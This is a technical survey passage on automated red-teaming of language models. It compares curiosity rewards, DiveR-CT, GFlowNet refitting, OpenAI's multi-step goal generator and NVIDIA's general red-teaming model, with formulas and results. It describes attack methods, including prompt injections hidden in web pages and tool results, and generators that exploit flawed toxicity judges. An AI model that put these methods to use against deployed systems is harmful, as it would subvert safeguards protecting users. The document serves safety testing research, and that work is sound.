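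$$B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}(x)=-\sum_n \mathrm{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal X}(x,n),\qquad B_{\cos}(x)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\cos(x,x')$$

Here $\mathcal X$ contains every test case the generator has written so far in training, and $n$ is the length of the word sequences that Self-BLEU compares. (The published formula for $B_{\cos}$ is a sum, but Hong and colleagues describe the term as bounded, which fits an average.)

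In the toy example from the start of the report, questions C and D each make the target fail 60% of the time, through unrelated faults. Suppose the history contains 90 versions of C and 10 of D, and that similarity is 1 between versions of the same question and 0.2 between C and D. Another version of C has an average similarity of 0.92 to the history, so with $\lambda_C=1$ its reward is $0.6-0.92=-0.32$. Another version of D has an average similarity of 0.28, so its reward is $0.6-0.28=0.32$, and training now favors D.

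However, a harmless question unlike either C or D also earns more than C, at $0-0.2=-0.2$. If novelty has too much weight, the generator can get high rewards by asking unusual questions that never cause a failure. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need tuning for this reason, although they used 1.0 for each novelty term and 0.01 for entropy throughout.

The generator was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, which they trained with PPO against three kinds of target:

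- For text continuation, the target was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. The generator read the first four words of a review and added a few more, and the target continued the text.
- For instruction following, the targets were a GPT-2 fine-tuned on instructions and Dolly, a model with 7 billion parameters. The generator read three sample instructions and wrote a fourth.
- The last target was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human preferences to avoid toxic replies.

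On text continuation, the curiosity-trained generator drew about as many toxic replies as one trained with only the judge's score and a KL penalty, but its test cases were much more varied. On instruction following, it also drew more toxic replies, perhaps because effective instructions are harder to find, so exploration helps more.

The variety scores are partly to be expected, since they measure Self-BLEU and embedding distance, which the novelty terms reward. A simple count of different test cases is better evidence. In further runs against Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, each with 120,000 test cases, the curiosity method found around 50,000 different ones whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity. The other reinforcement learning methods typically found about 500. Their counts also varied widely between runs. Four runs of the basic method against GPT-3.5 found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395.

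The ablations, all on text continuation, support the argument about memory. Raising the KL weight increased variety but reduced the share of toxic replies, and no setting matched the curiosity method on both. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 also increased variety, but variety remained well below that of the curiosity method at 0.7. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved embedding distance and the share of toxic replies, and left Self-BLEU unchanged. Adding the Self-BLEU reward improved both measures of variety, and all three terms together gave the most variety with a similar share of toxic replies. An entropy weight of 1.0, however, considerably reduced that share.

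Hong and colleagues also checked their main judge, a hate-speech classifier, by having GPT-4 label 3,000 of Dolly's replies for each method. They report a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94, but these figures don't match their table of agreements. In the table, both models call 23.6% of the replies toxic, and the classifier alone flags another 20.9%. The classifier's precision on toxic replies is therefore 23.6/44.5, or 53%, so nearly half of the replies it flagged were false alarms by GPT-4's labels, even though GPT-4 was told to count as toxic anything that might make someone uncomfortable. The reported figures fit the *non-toxic* replies, with the roles of the two models exchanged.

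### What the generator found in Llama 2

The paper's best-known claim is that this tiny generator found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2. Llama 2's developers had reported 0% toxic replies on a standard set of prompts, using a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech. Hong and colleagues switched to that classifier for this experiment and concluded that training on human preferences was not enough to make models safe.

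The printed examples don't support this. One test case asks for the most important thing a child can do for a parent. Llama 2 thanks the user and explains that the question isn't coherent, because children can't provide support. The classifier gives this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. The highest score in the main text, 94%, goes to a polite reply about becoming a doctor. In the appendix, a reply explaining that cats can't be friends with humans gets 98.7%. Some of the other test cases are garbled, but none of the printed replies is toxic in any ordinary sense.

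This looks like judge exploitation. Llama 2 had standing instructions to point out when a question made no sense, and the generator seems to have found slightly odd questions that trigger this response. The replies say that children, cats or cooks can't do something, which a classifier trained to detect subtle contempt for groups of people could well mistake for an insult. The generator did find a real fault, though not toxicity, since Llama 2 wrongly dismissed sensible questions and even denied that college football exists.

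The 196 recorded failures are also a small number. If this run produced 40,000 test cases, like the other instruction-following runs, the recorded failure rate was 0.49%. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200 would produce about as many failures by itself. Some of the unprinted replies may be toxic, but no person labelled them, and the authors probably printed their clearest cases.

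A comparison with people is weak evidence for the strength of automatic red teaming, although Hong and colleagues present it as a sign of that strength. Sixteen participants wrote 100 prompts for Llama 2, and none drew a reply that scored above 0.5. At a success rate of 0.49% per prompt, 100 prompts would all fail 61% of the time.

Other evidence supports this. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) reran the curiosity method with Llama Guard, a safety classifier that reads both the test case and the reply. The method found no failures in Llama 2. They also tested the hate-speech classifier that Hong and colleagues had used for their other targets. It gave toxicity scores between 0.72 and 0.96 to four plain refusals from Llama 2, while Llama Guard gave them 0.02 or less.

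So the Llama 2 experiment doesn't show that the generator drew any toxic replies. The results on weaker targets are more convincing, because many of Dolly's printed replies are plainly offensive. A novelty reward may even make the generator more likely to exploit the judge, since it pushes the generator towards unusual text.

### DiveR-CT: harmfulness as a constraint

In the curiosity method, harmfulness and novelty compete for weight in one sum. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, instead ask for the most varied test cases that are harmful *enough*. They argue that a tester has little reason to prefer a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, especially when the classifier is imperfect. The problem becomes

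$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]\ge c$$

where $R_{\mathrm{div}}$ combines the novelty rewards, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, and $c$ is a threshold such as 0.7. A second constraint, omitted here, limits gibberish. To solve the problem with PPO, Zhao and colleagues turn the constraint into a term with an adjustable weight, a *Lagrange multiplier*:

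$$\max_p\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)+\lambda\bigl(r(x,y)-c\bigr)\right]$$

Training raises $\lambda$ while the average score is below $c$, which gives harmfulness more weight, and lowers it once the average exceeds $c$, which gives novelty more weight. In practice, the average swings back and forth across the threshold. Zhao and colleagues think this helps because each swing gives the generator a chance to move from a familiar topic to a new one.

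The constraint only partly achieves the stated aim, because it applies to the *average* score. A reply that scores 0.96 still gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.83 whenever $\lambda$ is positive, and a generator can reach an average of 0.7 by mixing very toxic replies with harmless ones. The failure rates of 87%, 69% and 49% at thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 suggest that something like this happened.

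The other change concerns the reward for novelty in meaning. If $u(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ scaled to length 1, then the average similarity to $t$ earlier test cases is

$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\cos(x,x_i)=u(x)\cdot m,\qquad m=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}u(x_i)$$

The curiosity reward thus depends on the history only through one average vector, $m$. A generator can score well by moving away from $m$ in a single direction and staying there, since $m$ hardly changes once the history is long. Suppose a test case has an average similarity of 0.10 to 10,000 earlier ones, and the generator writes it 16 more times. The average rises only to 0.1014, so the repeats receive almost the same reward as the original. In Zhao and colleagues' plots, the embeddings from the curiosity method extend mostly in one direction.

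DiveR-CT compares each test case with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history, $\mathcal N_{16}(x)$:

$$B_{16}(x)=-\frac1{16}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal N_{16}(x)}\cos(x,x')$$

After 16 repeats, all the neighbours are copies, their average similarity is 1, and the novelty reward is at its minimum.

Zhao and colleagues tested both methods with two copies of a small instruction-tuned GPT-2, one as the generator and one as the fixed target. Each run produced 512,000 test cases, with the ToxiGen classifier as the judge. They adjusted the curiosity method's weight on harmfulness so that the two methods would have similar failure rates, which makes the comparison more informative.

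Besides Self-BLEU and embedding distance, they report the *Vendi score*, which estimates the effective number of different items in a sample. It is $\exp(-\sum_i\mu_i\ln\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities divided by the sample size. The Vendi score can detect differences in variety that average distance misses. If half of a sample is copies of one test case and half is copies of another, with a similarity of 0 between the two, the average distance is 0.50 and the Vendi score is 2. Fifty different test cases with pairwise similarities of 0.5 have nearly the same average distance, 0.49, but a Vendi score of about 13.

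| Method | Failure rate (%) | Variety of wording (1 − Self-BLEU) | Average embedding distance | Vendi score per 1,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score and KL penalty only | 88.5 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 10 |
| Curiosity | 86.8 | 0.570 | 0.360 | 76 |
| DiveR-CT, $c=0.9$ | 86.9 | 0.746 | 0.378 | 110 |
| Curiosity | 69.2 | 0.802 | 0.363 | 84 |
| DiveR-CT, $c=0.7$ | 68.6 | 0.834 | 0.391 | 123 |
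| Curiosity | 44.4 | 0.829 | 0.355 | 83 |
| DiveR-CT, $c=0.5$ | 48.5 | 0.843 | 0.402 | 128 |

(The Vendi scores use embeddings. Zhao and colleagues give them as fractions, apparently of a 1,000-item sample.)

DiveR-CT was more varied at every level, most clearly on the Vendi score. Both changes seem to contribute, but the ablations give different estimates of how much. At a failure rate of about 48%, adding the nearest-neighbour reward to the curiosity method raised its Vendi score from 83 to 102, which closed less than half the gap to DiveR-CT's 128. At a failure rate of about 69%, DiveR-CT without the nearest-neighbour reward scored 117, close to the full method's 123. That version also had the highest average embedding distance, 0.411, as one might expect, since it trains on exactly that quantity.

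Zhao and colleagues rescored the test cases with a second classifier to see whether the generators had exploited the judge. DiveR-CT's failure rates fell less than the curiosity method's, and the drops were larger at higher target rates. This check is hard to weigh because the main text names a Danish-language classifier as the second judge and the appendix names an English one.

When the target is well defended, the constraint can push the generator to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training keeps raising $\lambda$ until the recorded average reaches the threshold or $\lambda$ reaches its cap. If the target doesn't have enough real failures, the generator can only reach the threshold by finding responses that the judge wrongly counts as failures. Against the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the curiosity method's failure rate fell sharply, while DiveR-CT with $c=0.6$ kept up with the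 basic method. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the judge was still the ToxiGen classifier, which gave high scores to some harmless responses. It gave 94% to Llama 3's joke about a customer who wanted 40 cups of French fries, and up to 83% to Llama 3's polite refusals, in reply to the basic method's test cases, to provide nude pictures.

### Flow networks followed by refitting

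Lee and colleagues drop the idea of maximising a reward. A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, so an output with three times the reward should appear three times as often. Their reward for a test case is

$$R(x)=\exp\left(\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\log s(x,y)\right]\right)p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the judge's probability that the reply is harmful, averaged in practice over five replies. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how sharply the reward favours harmful replies and natural text.

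With the paper's settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, the reward is $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\bar s(x)^{10}$, where $\bar s$ is the geometric mean of the scores. This favours test cases that work reliably. If two test cases have the same $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, one whose replies all score 0.6 gets about 60 million times the reward of one whose replies score 0.99 half the time and 0.01 otherwise. DeepMind's 2022 reward had the opposite bias.

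Training minimises the *trajectory balance* loss:

$$\mathcal L(x)=\bigl(\log Z+\log p_\theta(x)-\log R(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $Z$ is a number learned along with the generator, and it should end up equal to the sum of all rewards. The loss is zero for every $x$ only if $p_\theta(x)=R(x)/Z$. Suppose there are two possible test cases, with rewards of 3 and 1, and the generator writes the first 90% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push that share towards 100%, while trajectory balance, with $Z=4$, would lower it to 75%.

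The flow network's target distribution has the same form as the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) show in *Active Attacks*, so the flow network does not aim for more variety. With the settings above, its target is also the distribution that ten perfect rounds of refitting would produce if $\bar s$ replaced the failure probability. In practice, the methods differ because the flow network's loss works for test cases from any source. Lee and colleagues drew about half of each batch from a *replay buffer* of earlier test cases and sampled the rest at varying temperatures. Test cases that succeeded early in training can therefore keep influencing the generator after it has stopped producing them.

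The flow network alone did well against GPT-2 and Dolly but poorly against targets with safety training, partly because the two factors of its reward are hard to balance. Lee and colleagues give an example of three grammatical requests with almost equally high harmfulness scores, whose log-probabilities under the reference model are about −83, −88 and −26. The third is at least $e^{57}$ times as probable as the others, so it gets nearly all the reward. Putting more weight on harmfulness makes the generator more likely to exploit the judge with unnatural text.

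They solve this by using the flow network mainly to collect test cases. During training, they save every test case with a harmfulness score of at least 0.7 and a log-probability of at least −100 under the reference model. They then discard the trained generator, return to the model they started from, and refit it on the saved test cases. Each one counts equally, so the enormous differences in reward don't affect the refitting.

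The generator was again a small GPT-2, which Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned on 3,003 existing harmful prompts. The table shows failure rates for generators trained against Gemma 2B, averaged over five runs of 1,024 test cases. Llama Guard was the judge.

| Method | Gemma 2B (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 70B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
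| Plain policy gradient | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |
| Flow network only | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| Flow network and refitting | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 66.6 |

The plain policy gradient produced nearly identical test cases, which worked almost every time on the training target and on Mistral but never on the two Llama models. The refitted generator succeeded less often on Gemma 2B but transferred to every model tried. In a separate experiment, 65% of the test cases from a generator trained against Llama 2 worked on GPT-4o.

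Refitting is also fast. Against Llama 2, the flow network took almost 42 hours to train and refitting took another two, compared with more than four days for the curiosity method. To attack a new target, a tester can run the saved test cases against it, keep those that work and refit again, without retraining the flow network. The procedure has also worked for others. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to newer models, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the generator and Gemma 3 4B as the target. The failure rate was 8% after the initial fine-tuning and 79% after the full procedure.

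### Storage, tuning and measured variety

| | Curiosity | DiveR-CT | Flow network and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester stores | Every earlier test case | Every earlier test case, with its embedding | A replay buffer with rewards, and a collection of successes |
| What the tester sets | Fixed weights for harmfulness, novelty, entropy and the KL penalty | Thresholds for harmfulness and gibberish, and fixed weights for the rest | $\beta$, $\gamma$ and two cut-offs for the collection |
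| How the authors measure variety | Self-BLEU and embedding distance | The same, plus Vendi scores and others | Average embedding distance |

Storage needs are unlikely to determine which method a tester chooses. The curiosity method needs only the vector $m$ for its embedding term, although Self-BLEU requires the earlier texts. DiveR-CT has to search all the embeddings for neighbours, but 512,000 embeddings of 384 numbers each take up less than a gigabyte. The flow network's stored test cases are the most useful to keep, because a tester can reuse them on other targets.

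DiveR-CT is the easiest to tune for a desired failure rate, since the threshold largely determines the result. With the curiosity method, a weight that works on one target may fail on a stronger one. The refitting stage makes the flow network less sensitive to $\beta$, but Zhao and colleagues object that the method relies on a curated set of harmful prompts to get started and does little to search for kinds of failure that the set doesn't already suggest. Their own method and the curiosity method start from ordinary instructions.

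The published variety scores aren't comparable across the three methods. Hong et al. and Zhao et al. measure variety among successful test cases, whereas Lee et al. report the average distance between all the test cases a generator writes, so unsuccessful ones can raise the score.

Counting distinct successes avoids this problem. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) took 1,024 test cases from each method and grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. PPO succeeded 92% of the time but produced only 3 groups, or 4 with a curiosity reward added. A flow network produced about 18 groups with a success rate of 94%. Kwon and colleagues don't mention refitting, so they may have used only the first half of the method. Few-shot prompting produced 21 groups from 26 successes, so it found more distinct failures than any of these trained generators.

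Their own version of the flow network reached 134 groups with a success rate of 93%. It removes $Z$, which is hard to estimate, by comparing test cases in pairs:

$$\mathcal L(x_1,x_2)=\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

It also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise. A third change seems to matter at least as much. Kwon and colleagues reject a test case only if its least probable tokens are too improbable, instead of multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability. In their ablation, this change alone raised the standard flow network from 14 groups to 67, and adding the pairwise loss raised it to 108. With no check on fluency, both losses led to gibberish and no successful test cases.

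Distinct groups of test cases don't necessarily represent different kinds of harm. Yun and colleagues print three test cases from a flow-network generator that are worded differently but all ask how to find out where someone is or lives.

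## Giving the generator a goal and several attempts

A novelty reward pushes a generator away from what it has already written but doesn't direct it toward anything in particular. Beutel and colleagues first prompt a language model to write a large and varied set of *goals*, each describing something to make the target do. They then use reinforcement learning to train a generator to effectively pursue whichever goal appears in its prompt.

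Putting a goal in the prompt doesn't by itself keep the test cases varied. Tava named a harmful behaviour in every prompt, but the test cases generated for the same behaviour still lost much of their variety. Beutel and colleagues therefore have the generator attempt each goal several times and reward it for making each attempt different from the last.

### Goals that come with their own judge

Each goal pairs an instruction with a criterion. To write goals for prompt injection, Beutel and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo a couple of these pairs and asked for 200 more. In one pair, the instruction is to tell the user they have won a car, and the criterion is "mentions winning a car". They used other requests to get phrases to repeat, trivia questions to answer, web addresses to link to, and styles to reply in, such as talking like a pirate.

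The goals for policy violations came from conversations in which people had tried to provoke an Anthropic model. A language model turned each opening message into a goal and a criterion. It was prompted to write narrow criteria, such as "explains in detail how to embezzle money" rather than "explains how to commit ...".

The criterion then becomes a yes/no question for a language model judge, and the score is the probability the judge gives to "yes". Beutel and colleagues call this a *rule-based reward*. It makes it possible to grade prompt injections. No general classifier can recognise a successful one, because whether a reply should mention winning a car, for example, depends on the request.

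The instruction also includes an example test case, which is a direct request for the behaviour. Such examples seldom work. The generator's prompt contains the goal, the example, and an instruction to write a better test case.

### Four rewards, multiplied

The reward for one attempt is a product:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{diff}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

- $R_{\text{success}}$ is the judge's probability of "yes" to the goal's question. For policy violations, it is the average of that probability and a score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier of harmful content.
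- $R_{\text{example}}$ rewards staying close to the example. If $s$ is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, the reward is $1/(1+e^{-10(s-0.75)})$, which gives 0.18 at a similarity of 0.6, 0.5 at 0.75 and 0.82 at 0.9. The examples differ from one another, so a generator that stays near each of them can't write the same thing for every goal. This term applies only to the first attempt.
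- $R_{\text{diff}}$ rewards differing from earlier attempts at the same goal, so it applies from the second attempt on.
- $R_{\text{length}}$ stays near 1 up to a length of 100 and falls to about 0.5 at 200, where it levels off. (The paper doesn't name the unit, but the printed test cases suggest characters.) Without this term, the generator could look more varied by adding arbitrary text. Beutel and colleagues also consider short test cases more valuable, since real people are more likely to come up with them.

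A term that doesn't apply is set to a constant.

The curiosity method adds its terms, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose one attempt scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference, while a second scores 0.5 on both. Adding gives both attempts 1.0, but multiplying gives 0.09 and 0.25. A test case that never causes a failure has a product of zero, however unusual it is. Beutel and colleagues found multiplication the most effective way to train the generator toward all its goals at once.

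Multiplication also has a drawback. If one factor is near zero, the product is too, even when the generator does well on the others. Beutel and colleagues say this hurts training, which is why the length term, which matters least, can't fall below 0.5.

### Several attempts at one goal

The attempts form a conversation between the generator and a short program. After each attempt, the program reports whether the test case succeeded, notes if it was too similar to earlier ones, and prompts the generator for a new one with the same goal. The target receives each test case separately. Training uses five attempts per goal and testing uses ten. The program reports a success for any reward above 0.1, which is a low threshold.

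Each attempt earns only its own reward (the reinforcement learning discount factor $\gamma$ is 0). The generator can therefore learn to use what earlier attempts revealed, but it has no incentive to make an attempt that fails but provides useful information for a later one. Beutel and colleagues chose this to keep the experiments simple and suggest planning as future work.

Later generators treat earlier attempts differently. In *CoER* (2026), the attempts in a sequence share a final reward, so an early one can get credit for a later success. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) shows the generator its best earlier test case for each training example and encourages it to improve on it. This should help the generator refine an attack, but presumably also makes it more likely to stick with its existing approach.

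The simplest reward for difference is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt:

$$1-\max_{t<T}\cos\bigl(\phi(x_t),\phi(x_T)\bigr)$$

Because the reward depends on the closest attempt instead of an average, a single near-copy is enough to lose it. But the generator can easily score well by changing the subject. In an invented embedding with four numbers, the first two represent the goal and the last two the style. The first attempt is $(0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)$.

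| Second attempt | Embedding | Reward from the full embedding | Reward from style only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, new style | $(0.8, 0, 0, 0.6)$ | 0.36 | 1 |
| New goal, same style | $(0, 0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | 0.64 | 0 |

With the full embedding, abandoning the goal earns the generator more reward than finding a new way to pursue it. Comparing only the last two numbers of the embedding makes finding a new way the better-rewarded choice.

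Real embeddings don't come with labelled coordinates, so Beutel and colleagues estimate which directions represent goals:

1. They embed the example test cases for all the goals in a training batch and collect the vectors as the columns of a matrix $G$.
2. A *QR decomposition* writes $G$ as a product of two matrices. The columns of the first, $Q$, are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the examples. This is the goal subspace.
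3. The matrix $P=QQ^{\top}$ projects any embedding onto that subspace, so $P\phi(x)$ is the part of a test case's embedding that some combination of the examples could account for.
4. Subtracting it leaves the style part, $\phi_{\text{style}}(x)=\phi(x)-P\phi(x)$.
5. The difference reward uses $\phi_{\text{style}}$ in place of $\phi$.

The separation is rough because the projection removes the examples' style along with their goals. It removes more as the batch grows, and would remove everything if the batch contained as many linearly independent examples as the embedding has dimensions.

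The last step rescales the result, because the closest of nine earlier attempts tends to be closer to the new one than the closest of two. The method subtracts the batch average, divides by the standard deviation plus 0.1, and applies another sigmoid. An attempt that differs from earlier ones by the average amount gets 0.5. If every attempt in the batch is equally repetitive, they all get 0.5, so the term only trains the generator to be more varied than it currently is.

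### Injected instructions

In both experiments the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The generator was about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, since a safety-trained model may refuse to write test cases.

For prompt injection, Beutel and colleagues used 4,664 goals for training and 1,102 others for testing. They inserted the generator's text into web pages the target was reading during training, and into the results of function calls during testing. They trained each method three times and averaged over all ten attempts. Diversity is the average cosine distance between test cases, and style diversity is the same measure computed after the projection.

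| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no training | 0.23 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Single-step training | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 32 ± 10 |
| Multi-step training | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 42 ± 4 |
| Multi-step training, style only | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 35 ± 3 |

Training made a large difference to the failure rate on goals the generator had never seen, in a setting it had not trained in. The judge answered the same kind of question to produce the reward and to measure the result, so the generator may have learned to exploit the judge. But checking whether a reply contains a given link is one of the easiest tasks a judge can have. The most likely false alarm may be a reply that quotes the injected instruction to warn the user about it.

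Single-step and multi-step training get nearly the same diversity scores, although multi-step training was designed to increase diversity. This is probably because Beutel and colleagues compare test cases for *different goals at the same step*, while the reward concerns different steps for the same goal. In the printed examples, the single-step generator writes nearly the same text on its tenth attempt as on its first, but this doesn't lower its diversity score. The multi-step generators change their text from attempt to attempt, and their diversity rises with the number of steps, even past the five they trained on. A tester who collects all ten attempts should therefore get more from the multi-step generators than the averages suggest.

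How much more varied the test cases are depends on what counts as a different test case. In the printed examples, the generator with the style reward changes its tone much more than its tactics. It begins with polite requests to put something at the start of the reply. By the tenth attempt it has added slang and jokes, but it usually still asks the target to put something at the start of the reply or before the answer.

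*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes the same weakness in two newer prompt-injection generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. It defines a strategy as the way an injection overrides the user's task, for instance by claiming that the task is already finished. Rewards for varied wording, embeddings or tokens let the generator rephrase one strategy indefinitely. *PIPETTE* instead breaks test cases down into a dictionary of reusable components, and gives extra reward to a *successful* test case that the known components can't explain. *PIPETTE* did not test the style projection, which compares embeddings of whole test cases and so seems open to the same objection.

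### Policy violations

The second experiment used 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals. A test case counted as successful if the Moderation API gave the target's reply a score of at least 0.5 in any category. Because this score doesn't depend on the goal, Beutel and colleagues could also train one generator with the 2022 method, using only the Moderation score and the length penalty, and another with the curiosity rewards.

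| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Failure rate (%) | Failures by the goal's own question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 | – |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 96 ± 5 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 69 ± 42 | 1 |
| Single-step training | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 89 ± 5 | 15 |
| Multi-step training | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 86 ± 9 | 3 |
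| Multi-step training, style only | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 79 ± 13 | 3 |

Judging by the first three columns, the method works as intended. Multi-step training has a failure rate 10 points lower than plain reinforcement learning, but its test cases are far more varied.

The comparison with the curiosity method is less certain. A spread of 42 points over three runs is very large. If it is a standard deviation, two runs near 93% and one near 20% would produce these figures. The test also put the curiosity generator at a disadvantage, because it had trained on single attempts but had to make ten in a row. The rate at which it found failures was high on the first attempt and then fell. Its novelty rewards also covered only the last ten batches instead of the whole history. However, Beutel and colleagues add that its test cases look fairly uniform to a human reader, more so than its diversity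 score implies.

The main problem with the multi-step generators is that they made the target do what the goal specified only 3% of the time (last column). OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which announced the method, describes a generator that tries to trick ChatGPT into giving each listed kind of illicit advice. In this experiment, the generator mostly elicited other replies that the Moderation API flagged. In one printed example, the goal was to have the target justify running someone over with a car, but by the tenth attempt the generator was asking about tax fraud.

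Beutel and colleagues explain that the generator had difficulty satisfying both judges at once and tended to satisfy only the Moderation API. This is unsurprising because $R_{\text{success}}$ averages the two judges' scores, the only place where the method adds scores instead of multiplying them. Suppose one test case ignores the goal, and the replies to it consistently score 0.95 from the Moderation API and 0.02 on the goal's question. Another pursues the goal, and the replies to it score 1 from both judges 30% of the time and 0 from both otherwise. The first has an average $R_{\text{success}}$ of 0.485, compared with 0.30 for the second.

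| | Average of the two scores | Product of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the goal | 0.485 | 0.019 |
| Pursues the goal | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Beutel and colleagues mention in a footnote that multiplying these two scores would change the learning dynamics, but they report no experiment. Multiplying might not have worked, because an untrained generator satisfies the Moderation API only 1% of the time. A combined score that also required meeting the goal would have given the generator very little to learn from at first.

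The generator followed the goal five times as often after single-step training as after multi-step training. The reward for similarity to the example applies only to the first attempt, so it does not keep later attempts close to the example. When the reward uses the full embedding, changing the subject also increases it. The style projection should have removed that incentive, but the generator with the style reward did no better.

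If the generator ignored its goals, the variety seems to have come from the similarity reward. In an ablation with one run per configuration, the similarity reward increased diversity considerably, while using the goals' questions without it gave results close to those of plain reinforcement learning. This makes the diversity scores less impressive, because a generator can get closer to an example by borrowing its words. Some of the printed test cases put a few words from the example inside a stock frame about crime fiction, which gives them different embeddings even though the underlying request is the same.

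None of this applies to prompt injection, where the goal's question was the only measure of success. Assigned goals seem to work when meeting them is the only way to earn the reward. Beutel and colleagues also warn that results varied a lot between runs and were sensitive to how they shaped the reward.

Longer sequences may themselves produce some variety. *There are Levels to It* (2025) trains a generator for dialogues of up to 30 steps without rewarding variety, and reports more varied test cases than its baselines.

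### NVIDIA's generator for unseen goals

A company that tests many models would like a generator that accepts a new goal in plain words without further training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) try to build one at NVIDIA. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for vulnerabilities and has a *detector*, usually a simple program, for each kind of failure. They kept these detectors out of the main training runs and used them to test the generator on goals it had not been trained on.

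The 15 training goals are mostly about offensive language, such as insults, threats, slurs and sexual content, with a few oddities such as Windows product keys. The six listed test goals all involve code or control characters:

- raw terminal control sequences, which can interfere with a user's terminal
- malware
- code that exploits a web template system
- Python, Ruby or Rust code that imports packages that don't exist (three separate goals)

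Given only a one-line description of the goal, a large model, Qwen3-235B, writes a rubric of five yes/no questions, a list of about 100 specific examples of the goal, and a list of about 20 ways to disguise a request. A "yes" on the rubric means that the target has done what the goal describes. Each prompt for the generator combines the goal with one example and one disguise. This produced 36,220 prompts for training and 29,400 for the unseen goals.

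The variety comes from the prompts, as in the OpenAI method, but here each prompt specifies the tactic as well as the goal. The generator makes one attempt per prompt and doesn't see earlier attempts.

The generator was Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model *with* safety training, and Padmakumar and colleagues trained it with GRPO in groups of five. The reward has three levels:

$$R=\begin{cases}-0.2&\text{if no test case can be extracted from the output}\\0&\text{if the test case fails}\\1&\text{if it succeeds by the rubric}\end{cases}$$

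The lowest reward level, for malformed outputs, helps early in training, when many groups contain no success. If one of five unsuccessful outputs is malformed, it gets an advantage of $-2$ and the others get $0.5$, so the generator at least learns the format. If one output succeeds, three are well-formed but fail, and one is malformed, their advantages are about $1.97$, $-0.37$ and $-0.84$, respectively.

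Padmakumar and colleagues trained the generator against three target models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Mixtral 8x22B). For each target, they selected the checkpoint that did best on held-out prompts for the training goals. The best checkpoint overall was trained against Gemma, which also served as the judge. The table shows average failure rates.

| Generator | Training goals (%) | Unseen goals (%) |
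|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 33.9 | 20.9 |
| Trained against Gemma 3 12B | 85 | 29.4 |
| Trained against Qwen3-8B | – | 37.8 |

The untrained model is a strong baseline because its prompts already include an example and a disguise. Training added 51 points on the familiar goals and between 8 and 17 on the unseen ones. The gain on unseen goals is unlikely to come from exploiting the judge, because the detectors that measured it were never used to reward the generator. But the unseen goals were also scored by detectors instead of a rubric, so the table doesn't show how much of the smaller gain is due to the new goals and how much to the new measure.

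Results varied widely between goals. On some unseen goals, the trained and untrained generators both scored zero. One of these goals was leaking private data through an image's URL. Both generators failed because the prompts didn't make clear that the target had to produce an image, which the detector checked for. The generator's goal therefore differed slightly from the one it was graded on. This problem will sometimes arise in any pipeline that starts from a one-line description, and Padmakumar and colleagues recommend checking the descriptions carefully.

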